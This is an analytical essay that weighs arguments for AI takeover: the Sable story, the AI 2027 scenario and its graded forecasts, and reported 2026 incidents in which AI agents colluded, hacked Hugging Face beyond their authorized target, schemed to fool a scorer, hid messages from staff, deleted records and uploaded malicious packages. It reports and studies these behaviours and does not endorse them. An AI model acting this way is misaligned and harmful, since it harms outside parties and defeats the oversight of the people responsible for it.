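Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with its president, Nate Soares. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Three of the book's chapters tell the story of an AI system called Sable.

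*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarizes the plot. Sable gets around its safety measures and steals its own *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. It uses them to run a copy of itself where nobody is watching. It gains access to biology labs and starts a pandemic that lasts for years. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks but blame human hackers. Sable then improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and launches probes into space.

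Scott Alexander notes in his review on Astral Codex Ten that Yudkowsky and Soares present the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as just an example. Readers aren't meant to prepare for its particular events. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, explains in his own review that the book makes no claim about when superintelligence will arrive, how developers will build it or what steps it will take to kill people. The book treats these as *hard calls*, because small changes in the world could alter the answers.

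An *easy call* is a prediction about where things end up. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two examples from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nobody knows which numbers will win the lottery or which numbers you will pick, but you can be almost sure that you won't win. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will be in ten minutes, but physicists know the ice will melt because they know "where almost all paths lead". Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome of building superintelligence is predictable in the same way.

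Both examples work because we know something about how likely the possible outcomes are. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has about 14 million possible results, all equally likely. If the organizers had fixed the draw in your favor, you could no longer work out your chances from the number of combinations. To predict that the ice cube will melt, we need to know the temperature. In a glass of very cold brine, the molecules are just as hard to follow, but the ice stays frozen. We can sometimes predict the end without knowing the path, but our ignorance of the path is no reason to expect one end over another.

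### What a chess engine's win depends on

MIRI has long used chess to make the same point. The chess program Stockfish is far stronger than any person. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it does, but you can be confident from its Elo rating that it will beat you. For the comparison to carry over to AI and humanity, three things that are true of chess must also be true of them.

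The comparison with chess holds only if the two sides have opposed goals. In chess, one player's win is the other's loss, but people and AI systems could have goals that overlap or have little to do with each other. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, and that what it wants will be strange. Alexander retells their example of Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users chatting. Once superintelligent, Mink might have no use for people because it prefers artificial chat partners, or meaningless strings of text that trigger its sense of a good chat more strongly than conversation does.

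Yudkowsky and Soares also say that most of the goals that could lead an AI system to act friendly would end badly if the system pursued them to the limit. As with the lottery, whether this makes a bad outcome likely depends on how likely each goal is. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare the argument to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. One could claim that most of the possible reasons for sharing cookies are not generous, but that is no evidence of a plot to poison everybody. Developers also don't pick an AI system's goals at random, since they test the system and change it. Kraus points out that evolution, by contrast, had no engineer who could pause it and check how things were going. Still, a test can show only how a system behaves during the test, so developers may have removed fewer bad goals than they think.

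Predicting who will win requires knowing the gap in strength. Stockfish's rating comes from many games, but humanity has never fought a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that each obstacle in the Sable story is also a place where people could strengthen their defenses. Labs could control access more strictly. AI companies could protect their models' weights better and have cheaper models check everything a stronger one writes for signs of malice.

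Christiano thinks the gap may become large soon. In October 2026 he said there was a real chance of AI systems within six to 18 months that humanity would find very hard to defeat, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the podcast's host, who summarized Christiano as giving a one in three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. That is much higher than the 4 percent he gave for loss of control over a year. The estimates differ partly because a system able to overthrow a government might not try to, or people might decide not to build it.

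Finally, the AI's advantage must hold whichever path events take. Stockfish beats you after any sensible opening, but the rules give it the same pieces as you. If it started without its queen and both rooks, a grandmaster would expect to win. People start with nearly all the world's land, factories and weapons, and they own the computers that AI systems run on. To take over, AI systems would have to get from there to a position where those advantages no longer matter. Yudkowsky and Soares do believe that one kind of path is safe, since they propose an international treaty to stop the research, so their easy call applies only once somebody has built a superintelligence.

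Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, had raised similar objections in an online discussion. He asked why we should imagine a game in which one side must lose, and why all humans should be on one side and all AI systems on the other. He also asked whether the AI system would want to win, and whether winning would mean killing everybody or just ending up richer. He thought the chess comparison is convincing only while these points stay vague, and that once somebody fills in the details, it looks much weaker than the rule that Stockfish beats people.

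Barnett's objection differs from the familiar complaint that a detailed story is less likely than a vague one. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that each added detail makes the exact Sable story less likely, because they don't rely on those details. But Barnett's details are premises their argument needs.

Another participant offered chemistry as an example, because the stable end of a reaction is easy to predict while the steps in between are hard even to observe. Barnett answered that chemists have strong evidence that reactions settle into an equilibrium, but he had seen no such evidence that the world would reach one particular state after AGI, or that humans would be dead in it.

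Yudkowsky and Soares have answers to most of Barnett's questions. Kraus reports that they expect AI systems to cooperate with one another and leave people out, because nobody will know how to keep any AI on the human side. They also expect a superintelligence to see little use in keeping humans around, so it could get rid of them without hating them. These answers may be right, but they depend on the book's separate arguments about what AI systems will want, not on the chess comparison. The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* recommends the book to the general public but says it leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered.

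### How much do extra routes add?

A common reply to people who find Sable's path unlikely is that a superintelligence would have many other paths. This argument can be strong, depending on what the paths have in common.

Suppose AI systems have five ways to take over, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and that these are independent, meaning the failure of one doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent, even though no single route is likely to succeed. With 20 such routes, the chance of at least one success would be 88 percent.

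Now suppose that every route needs the same condition, such as a misaligned system that is already much stronger than its opponents, and that this condition has a 20 percent chance of being met. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall, so it must succeed half the time when the condition holds. The chance that at least one succeeds is then:

0.2 × (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 0.19

The total falls from 41 percent to 19 percent, and even a thousand more routes could not raise it above 20 percent. The flood in the reactor example was a shared cause that could defeat several safeguards at once, whereas the shared condition here can close every route to takeover at once.

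Alexander puts MIRI's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity at around 95 to 99 percent. If we give the shared condition a 95 percent chance and keep the other assumptions, the total becomes 92 percent. The number of routes is the same in both cases, so somebody who says 19 percent and somebody who says 92 disagree about whether people will build a misaligned system that is strong enough, not about how inventive a superintelligence would be. More stories like Sable's would not settle that disagreement.

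Skeptics can make the opposite mistake by assuming that one failed step ends the plan. If the Sable story has six steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working, the plan succeeds only 26 percent of the time when Sable gets one try at each. With two independent ways to complete each step, each step would work 96 percent of the time and the plan 78 percent. The second attempts may not be independent, though, because a failed theft of weights could alert the company and make later steps harder. In the story nobody ever suspects an AI system, which Kraus finds implausible in a world that already has one as capable as Sable. This assumption matters more than the microscopic factories, because any takeover that takes time and leaves traces needs people to miss the traces or respond too late.

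Alexander considers a similar objection about timing. A skeptic can say that superintelligence may take many years to build, many more to spread through the economy, and longer still to become more powerful than people, so the danger could be a century away if every stage is slow. Alexander answers that it is hard to assign reasonable probabilities to these stages and get less than a 5 to 10 percent chance of disaster within the next decade. He puts his own overall estimate below 25 percent. He doesn't show the calculation, but he is right that several doubtful steps can still leave a risk worth acting on, though this argument doesn't support the near certainty in the book's title.

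### Can anyone test the theory?

In November 2025 Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a broader charge. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for predictions about weaker systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They argue that a theory that predicts nothing until superintelligence arrives is impossible to refute in practice.

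The book's online supplement offers as evidence six kinds of bad behavior by AI models, including blackmail in an experiment, cheating on programming tasks and encouraging users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what one would expect if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that such behavior is rare in AI models. They write that millions of people use these systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody.

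In a point-by-point response to the essay, LessWrong user S.K. argues that some AI behavior does look alien, such as several chatbots' fascination with spirals. S.K. also considers the absence of plots weak evidence, because no current system could survive without people or take over the world, so it would gain nothing by trying. Nor would human-like drives be reassuring, in S.K.'s view, since ordinary human drives did not stop Germans from supporting the Nazis.

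Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a chatbot's friendliness is not much evidence about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. That is reasonable, but they can't treat bad behavior as strong support for their theory and good behavior as irrelevant. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a hidden hostile goal, and you expect a hostile model to pass a test 60 percent of the time and a harmless one 90 percent. If failing the test raises the chance that the model is hostile to 80 percent, passing must lower it, though by less, to 40 percent.

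Both sides wrote before the AI agent breaches of 2026. (An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.) Christiano has stated that public evidence from recent incidents makes it more than a theoretical possibility that training for reward could lead agents to undermine human control. This counts against anyone who thought the idea was pure speculation, but Barnett and colleagues had already named *reward hacking* as one of the most plausible future risks. (Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score without doing what its developers intended.) An agent that breaks rules to get a better score therefore fits their view about as well as it fits Yudkowsky's.

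Alexander's reply doesn't answer Barnett and colleagues, because he objects to a much stricter demand than theirs. He rejects the demand that nobody warn of a catastrophe without a precise mathematical model of when and why it will happen. People who make this demand, he says, also worry about AI spreading bias or eroding trust, and they have no such model for those harms.

The remaining disagreement is about whether people can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can kill everyone, when mistakes are survivable, and a time after, when safety methods must work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, in which engineers could correct problems as they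 did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by comparing AI systems to dragons that people raise as slaves. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly makes little difference, they argue, because once grown they will turn on their owners together. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between before and after, but he doesn't rule one out.

Researchers can test part of this without building a superintelligence. If methods that make one generation of AI systems safe keep working on the next, stronger one, that supports step-by-step improvement, while more frequent failures as the systems improve would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett and colleagues cite OpenAI's models, which became much better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Less encouragingly, Rob Wiblin, summarizing Christiano's lectures in Christiano and Wiblin, reports that models sometimes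 learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalize cheating. Both can be true, because a model may follow most instructions better than its predecessor and also be better at hiding when it doesn't.

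## AI 2027, a dated scenario checked against events

The four takeover stories compared above give no dates, so nobody can check their timing against events. In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which does give dates. In it, an American company builds a superintelligence in December 2027, and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. The story moves forward a few months at a time, with figures for revenue, computing power and test scores. Its stated goal was "predictive accuracy", which Wack's team at Shell had refused to promise.

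Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel to his 2021 story. Eli Lifland, a co-author, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting program at the research organization RAND. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

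The title of AI 2027 led many readers to think that it predicted superintelligence in 2027. AI 2027 treated that as the most likely single year, but the median estimates behind the scenario were somewhat later. If an event has a 20 percent chance of happening in 2027 and a smaller chance in each of many later years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably happen later.

### How the takeover happens

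AI 2027 calls the leading American company OpenBrain and its AI systems Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. OpenBrain wants each system to help build the next one.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster |
| February 2027 | China steals the weights of Agent-2, and the race tightens |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any person, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it |
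| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than people at AI research, has goals of its own and secretly holds back safety research that could expose it; OpenBrain's staff find signs of this |
| October 2027 | Somebody leaks the staff's warning to the press, but a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 because China is only two months behind |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 |
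| 2028 | Agent-5 advises the government and manages fast-growing robot factories |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor, and people take this for a peace deal |
| 2030 | The successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons |

Agent-4 stays inside the company, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable, which steals its own weights and escapes. Lifland explains why in *50* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. The leading AI companies control most of the chips, so an escaped system would have few to run on and would soon fall behind the systems it left. People might also notice the escape and unite against it. If Agent-4 stays, it can design its successor, and officials come to rely on that successor because it gives better advice than anyone else. A company that watched only for escapes would miss this kind of takeover.

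Lifland says the team wrote what it thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the systems would be misaligned and whether the government would get involved, but knew that many details were improbable. He recalls giving Agent-4's particular goals a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50 percent, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. But he considers the loss of control "overdetermined" once everybody defers to misaligned systems. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's easy call, except that Lifland applies it only to the final stage, after that deference. In his view, people in the scenario have lost control by the end of 2027, more than two years before anybody dies as a result.

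AI 2027 also has a second ending, in which the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, the new system turns out to be aligned, and people survive. The authors thought this ending less likely. They tried to write a version in which people needed more than a few months to solve the problem, but could not find one that seemed politically realistic.

### How the authors graded 2025

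Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They gave each numerical prediction a *pace multiplier*, where 1 means that events kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. They then averaged across categories of predictions, such as computing power and revenue. Progress came out at 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace, depending on the kind of average, and they settled on roughly 65 percent.

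If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75 percent and the median 84. Both are higher than the average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven were exactly on schedule, the other eight would have to average about 53 percent to give a mean of 75. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will buy than about what AI systems will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, and they can't have chosen this method to look better, since it lowered their grade.

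Some predictions came much closer than others. The story's figures are for OpenBrain, and the authors compared the financial ones with OpenAI's:

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
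| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming score rose 2.5 points from its starting value of 72 percent, while *AI 2027* had predicted a rise of 13. Even at the end of 2025, the best score was only 81 percent. Forecasters in a separate survey were also too optimistic, predicting 88 percent for the end of the year. They predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue, while *AI 2027* was 10 percent too low for OpenAI's. The two revenue figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that *AI 2027* was more accurate than the survey on revenue and no more accurate on programming.

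How well AI 2027 predicted progress in coding depends on whether the prediction is taken to be its underlying model or its published graph. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures their *time horizon*, the length of the coding tasks they can complete with a given reliability, timed by how long a skilled person would take. At 80 percent reliability, time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of AI 2027's April 2025 model. The graph published with the story contained an error and showed a steeper curve. A strict examiner would use that curve, since it is the one readers saw, and time horizons grew at only 0.66 times its pace.

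Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the story's descriptions to be on schedule too. In 2025, companies sold AI agents as personal assistants, but few people used them, while programmers took up coding agents quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some of these predictions were easy. For example, they had described a company writing a document about how its model should behave, which companies were already doing when the story came out. They were less sure how to grade their claim that chatbots would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, because Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025.

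AI 2027 places its year of rapid progress in 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32 (21 / 0.65), and the period of rapid progress would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which would move this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data put the pace closer to 75 percent. By the same division, the period would begin around August 2027 and end in late 2028.

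At the end of 2025, the AI 2027 team expected AI to take longer to develop than they had at the start of the year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, shortened the team's estimates slightly again.

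### Pace and setting, but not the takeover

The grades cover how fast AI improved, how much money it earned and what the industry looked like. They don't test whether the takeover would happen as described, because every step of it comes later in the story. The two endings diverge only when the committee votes in October 2027, so they get the same grade for 2025, although almost everybody dies in one and people survive in the other.

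*AI 2027* describes its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because they largely extend existing trends in straight lines. In 2027 the AI systems begin to speed up AI research, and the scenario says that the year's progress could plausibly go five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. It compares forecasting from October 2027 onward to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. A good grade for 2025 is therefore mainly evidence that the scenario extends trends well. Wack's complaint about forecasters was that this works until the world changes, which happens in 2027 in the scenario.

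Some errors about the setting do matter for the takeover, which requires one company to be far enough ahead that the government depends on its AI. If three companies are level, officials can consult other systems, and a company with a trustworthy AI could use it to watch for rogue ones. Lifland agrees that power would be less concentrated, but he suspects that a small lead would become decisive once AI systems were very capable. A close race also makes it harder to slow down. In the story, the committee voted to continue because its rival was only two months behind. The narrow lead of 2025 therefore makes the government less likely to depend on a single company's AI, but it also makes a decision to continue more likely.

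Secrecy is another such condition. In the story, OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself for months. A reader commenting on Lifland and Kokotajlo's February grades estimated that the public was then getting the best coding agents after only about a month. The reader also doubted that any company was in the lead, since each was ahead in something different. Both objections are more relevant to the takeover than the revenue figures.

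In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 and its successors think in long lists of numbers that people cannot read. If the systems that automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, according to the scenario, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story should be more hopeful. Researchers can check this before any takeover, and they would learn more about the mechanism from it than from another year of test scores. The AI agent breaches of 2026 also bear on the mechanism, but the February grades came too early to include them.

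### What outsiders made of it

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they published all the predictions and results so that others could check them. The most detailed outside criticism concerned the model behind the dates. Lifland told Filan that Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal had found real problems in it. The team corrected some of them, and a revision in July 2025 made its median date for superhuman coding a year and a half later. Lifland rejects titotal's more general view that such forecasts have little value.

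One difficulty is that the model lets progress speed up as it goes along. Suppose time horizons take four months to double, and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. All of them together, however many there are, take no more than:

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

After 40 months the formula gives an infinite time horizon, meaning AI systems could finish a task of any length. If each doubling takes only 5 percent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months. If the doublings don't get shorter at all, it never does. The forecast depends heavily on which case is right, but a few years of measurements are hardly enough to distinguish them. Lifland agrees that changing how much each doubling shortens can shift the results a great deal. When he spoke to Filan, his median for AGI was 2035 and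 Kokotajlo's was 2030, although both had worked on the same scenario.

### An earlier story by the same author

Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had a better record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on to 2026. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the results with him and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

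Kokotajlo was right about how AI systems would become more capable. In 2021 the best-known language models mostly continued a piece of text. He reasoned that developers would train them to answer questions, then to write notes to themselves before answering, and then to work in groups, which he called "bureaucracies", in which one copy checks another's work. In his scenario, companies in 2025 gain more from letting models run longer than from making them bigger. Developers took these steps at roughly the times he gave, though he told Collier that he had been lucky with the exact years. Much as Shell's planners did with the rain on the Ganges, he started with a technology that already existed and asked what people would do with it next.

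His largest error was about propaganda. He expected political campaigns, governments and websites to measure how each piece of content changed people's opinions, and to train AI systems to produce whatever changed them most. This would be expensive, so smaller groups would have to use the larger groups' systems and accept their censorship. By 2026 the internet would split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people would stay in one territory and believe what it promoted.

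Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed" on this. Conservatives and liberals did drift toward different social networks, but Musk's purchase of Twitter had more to do with it than AI did. Kokotajlo had also assumed that technology companies would continue to use moderation to favor the left, but several stopped. He is not sure how wrong he was, since people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He points out that the technical steps he described were possible. His error was in predicting how companies and political groups would use the technology, and *AI 2027* also depends on guesses about how a committee, a president and the Chinese government would act.

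He was right that useful AI agents would arrive but wrong about how developers would train them. He expected developers to train language models on games, beginning with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another, and useful assistants to follow in 2026. Developers instead trained the assistants mostly on mathematics, programming and web research. His essay would have helped someone decide whether to prepare for AI assistants in 2026, but it would have misled someone deciding which research to watch.

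We can't judge how much to trust the method from one success. Kokotajlo wrote the essay for a workshop on stories of this kind, and people may remember his because it did well. He expected critics to use its errors against him, and challenged them to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story from 2021. That is a fair test of whether he did better than others, but even the best available story can be wrong about the step that matters. Collier finds parts of the second half of *AI 2027* implausible, though the earlier essay makes her nervous about dismissing it.

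### Why detail convinces people

Lifland told Filan that a danger seems more real to people in a scenario than in an abstract argument. He counts this as an advantage, since more people will read to the end and take the danger seriously. This is also a reason to be careful, because added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true.

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called violations of this rule the *conjunction fallacy*. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank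 teller who was not a feminist.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem, because each participant saw only one version. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was higher, at 0.47 percent compared with 0.14 percent, even though the first group's question covered a break for any reason. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

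The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political forecasts for two decades, found a related effect in people who worked through scenarios themselves. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports asking specialists to judge how likely several possible futures for Canada were, including the secession of Quebec, and then to think through how each could come about. Afterwards they rated many of the futures as more likely, and their probabilities added up to well over 100 percent. Flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, showed the strongest effect, apparently because they could find something plausible in every story.

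Readers of *AI 2027*, like readers of the six-step Sable story, can easily overrate the whole scenario even if they are reasonable to accept each step. If a story has ten steps, each 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, it has only an 11 percent chance of coming true. Even if each step were 95 percent likely, the chance would be only 60 percent. Tetlock's specialists could notice that their probabilities added up to more than 100 percent, but someone who reads a single scenario has no total to check. One remedy is to write several incompatible stories and make their probabilities, plus the probability that none of them happens, add up to 100 percent.

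Detail can also correct the opposite error. People who saw a shortened fault tree gave too little weight to the failures it left out, and people may also underestimate a danger that nobody has described. Kokotajlo adds that writing a story down can make it less believable, because the author discovers that the parts don't fit together. This happened when the team tried and failed to write a safer ending. Their failure is weak evidence that no such ending exists, since in 2021 Kokotajlo also didn't think of how developers would train agents.

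### The story as a yardstick

*AI 2027* doesn't claim that all of its events will happen. Kokotajlo told Collier that a complete story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that he writes stories in addition to ordinary forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a way to use such a story even though it is almost certainly wrong somewhere. A forecaster writes down a detailed course of events, waits, measures how far and how fast the world has moved along it, and adjusts the forecast.

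This answers the objection based on the arithmetic of ten steps, because a scenario used as a yardstick doesn't have to come true. It also explains why AI 2027 does not use the most likely event for every month. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3 percent chance each month. A scenario built only from the most likely events would leave it out and be too calm, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97<sup>24</sup>, or about 52 percent.

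The method works best for quantities that increase steadily. If revenue reaches a predicted level six months late, the forecaster can push back the dates for later levels. But a pace multiplier, such as 65 percent, can't be applied to a single event like a committee's vote. If the real decision falls to a court or a single executive, or if nobody ever finds evidence against the AI, the multiplier doesn't help predict what comes next. Testing the takeover would require predictions about earlier and smaller versions of its steps, such as how companies respond when their own staff report signs of sabotage.

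They had also hoped that other people would write competing stories, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes. Lifland told Filan that he was disappointed by how few good ones there were, given how many people had read *AI 2027*. He thinks it gave many newcomers to AI safety a clearer idea of the danger, which is plausible but hard to check. It is also hard to tell whether it changed any government's decisions. The team had said that it did not endorse many of the choices in either ending, so officials who took the story seriously still had no plan to follow. In July 2026 the team published one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what it thinks governments should do, and proposals for American regulation followed in August. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo testified on September 30 before a Senate subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management.

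## The AI agent breaches of 2026, compared with the stories

In July 2026, fifteen months after *AI 2027* came out, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Other incidents came to light over the following months. The incidents made it easier to compare the takeover stories with what AI agents actually do, partly because the agents had written out their reasoning as they worked.

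Most of what we know about the break-in comes from two reports dated August 26. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and the reasons they gave. Two of its authors work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

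### A test with impossible questions

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents ran in a sealed environment, and OpenAI turned off some of the usual safeguards to find out the most they could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

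Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant every agent to work alone, but on July 8 an agent stuck on one of these tasks noticed signs of other agents and left a message asking for help. Within a few hours more than 50 were exchanging messages, and by July 13 about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

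The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit the flags because they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. (Words like "believed" refer here to the reasoning that the agents wrote down.) OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags, but they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some thought that Hugging Face might hold clues about how the scorer worked, and about 700 agents took part in attacking the company from July 11 to 13.

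OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most mainly wanted to understand the scorer, which better explains why agents that already had the flags kept going. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These numbers are rough because an AI model sorted the motives and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

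One agent wrote in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server", and many others acknowledged that the attack went beyond their task. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which suggested in July that the agents may not have thought they were cheating. At least one agent called the attack malicious and stayed out. But of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for several hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

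Few of the agents had a clear plan. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers aimed to find something useful and "help broader ecosystem", meaning the other agents. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that others could learn from the result. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which agents had learned to work together through an official tool.

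### A week before OpenAI knew

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over parts of OpenAI's systems, and on July 20, a week after the attack had ended, they connected the two events. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that they learned of the connection when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and found that it had already done so because of the attack.

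There had been signs since May. In a training run that month, an agent that lacked a file left other agents a note that ended "upload if found!" Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. Later in May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced an alert to agents in the security test but let the test continue. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and staff found that somebody had taken control of it. Staff fixed the weakness, erased the messages and restarted the tests on July 7, but the next day the agents had a new way to leave messages.

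Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling such incidents hadn't understood what the messages meant. People repaired the faulty equipment but overlooked the behavior that would cause trouble again, as they had after the Davis-Besse accident.

On July 20, the day it made the connection, OpenAI also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a different experience with long-running agents. The article reports that OpenAI staff had seen failures that none of the company's pre-release tests had caught, and had paused access to the model.

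The outside investigation had limits too. OpenAI chose the dates it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives these as July 7 to 13, while Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on June 26, though almost everything they read dated from July 7 or later. They had six days at OpenAI and too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. They also did not examine how training had produced the behavior.

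Our only source on that question is OpenAI's own account. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a good score, which made it more likely to do something similar again. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased during the training runs that produced the research model.

### Not only in security tests

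Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, summarized by Hindustan Times, all in security tests that somebody had mistakenly connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. Unlike the OpenAI case, the Opus 4.7 case looks more like mistaken identity than a decision to break the rules, and a model with good intentions could have made the same mistake.

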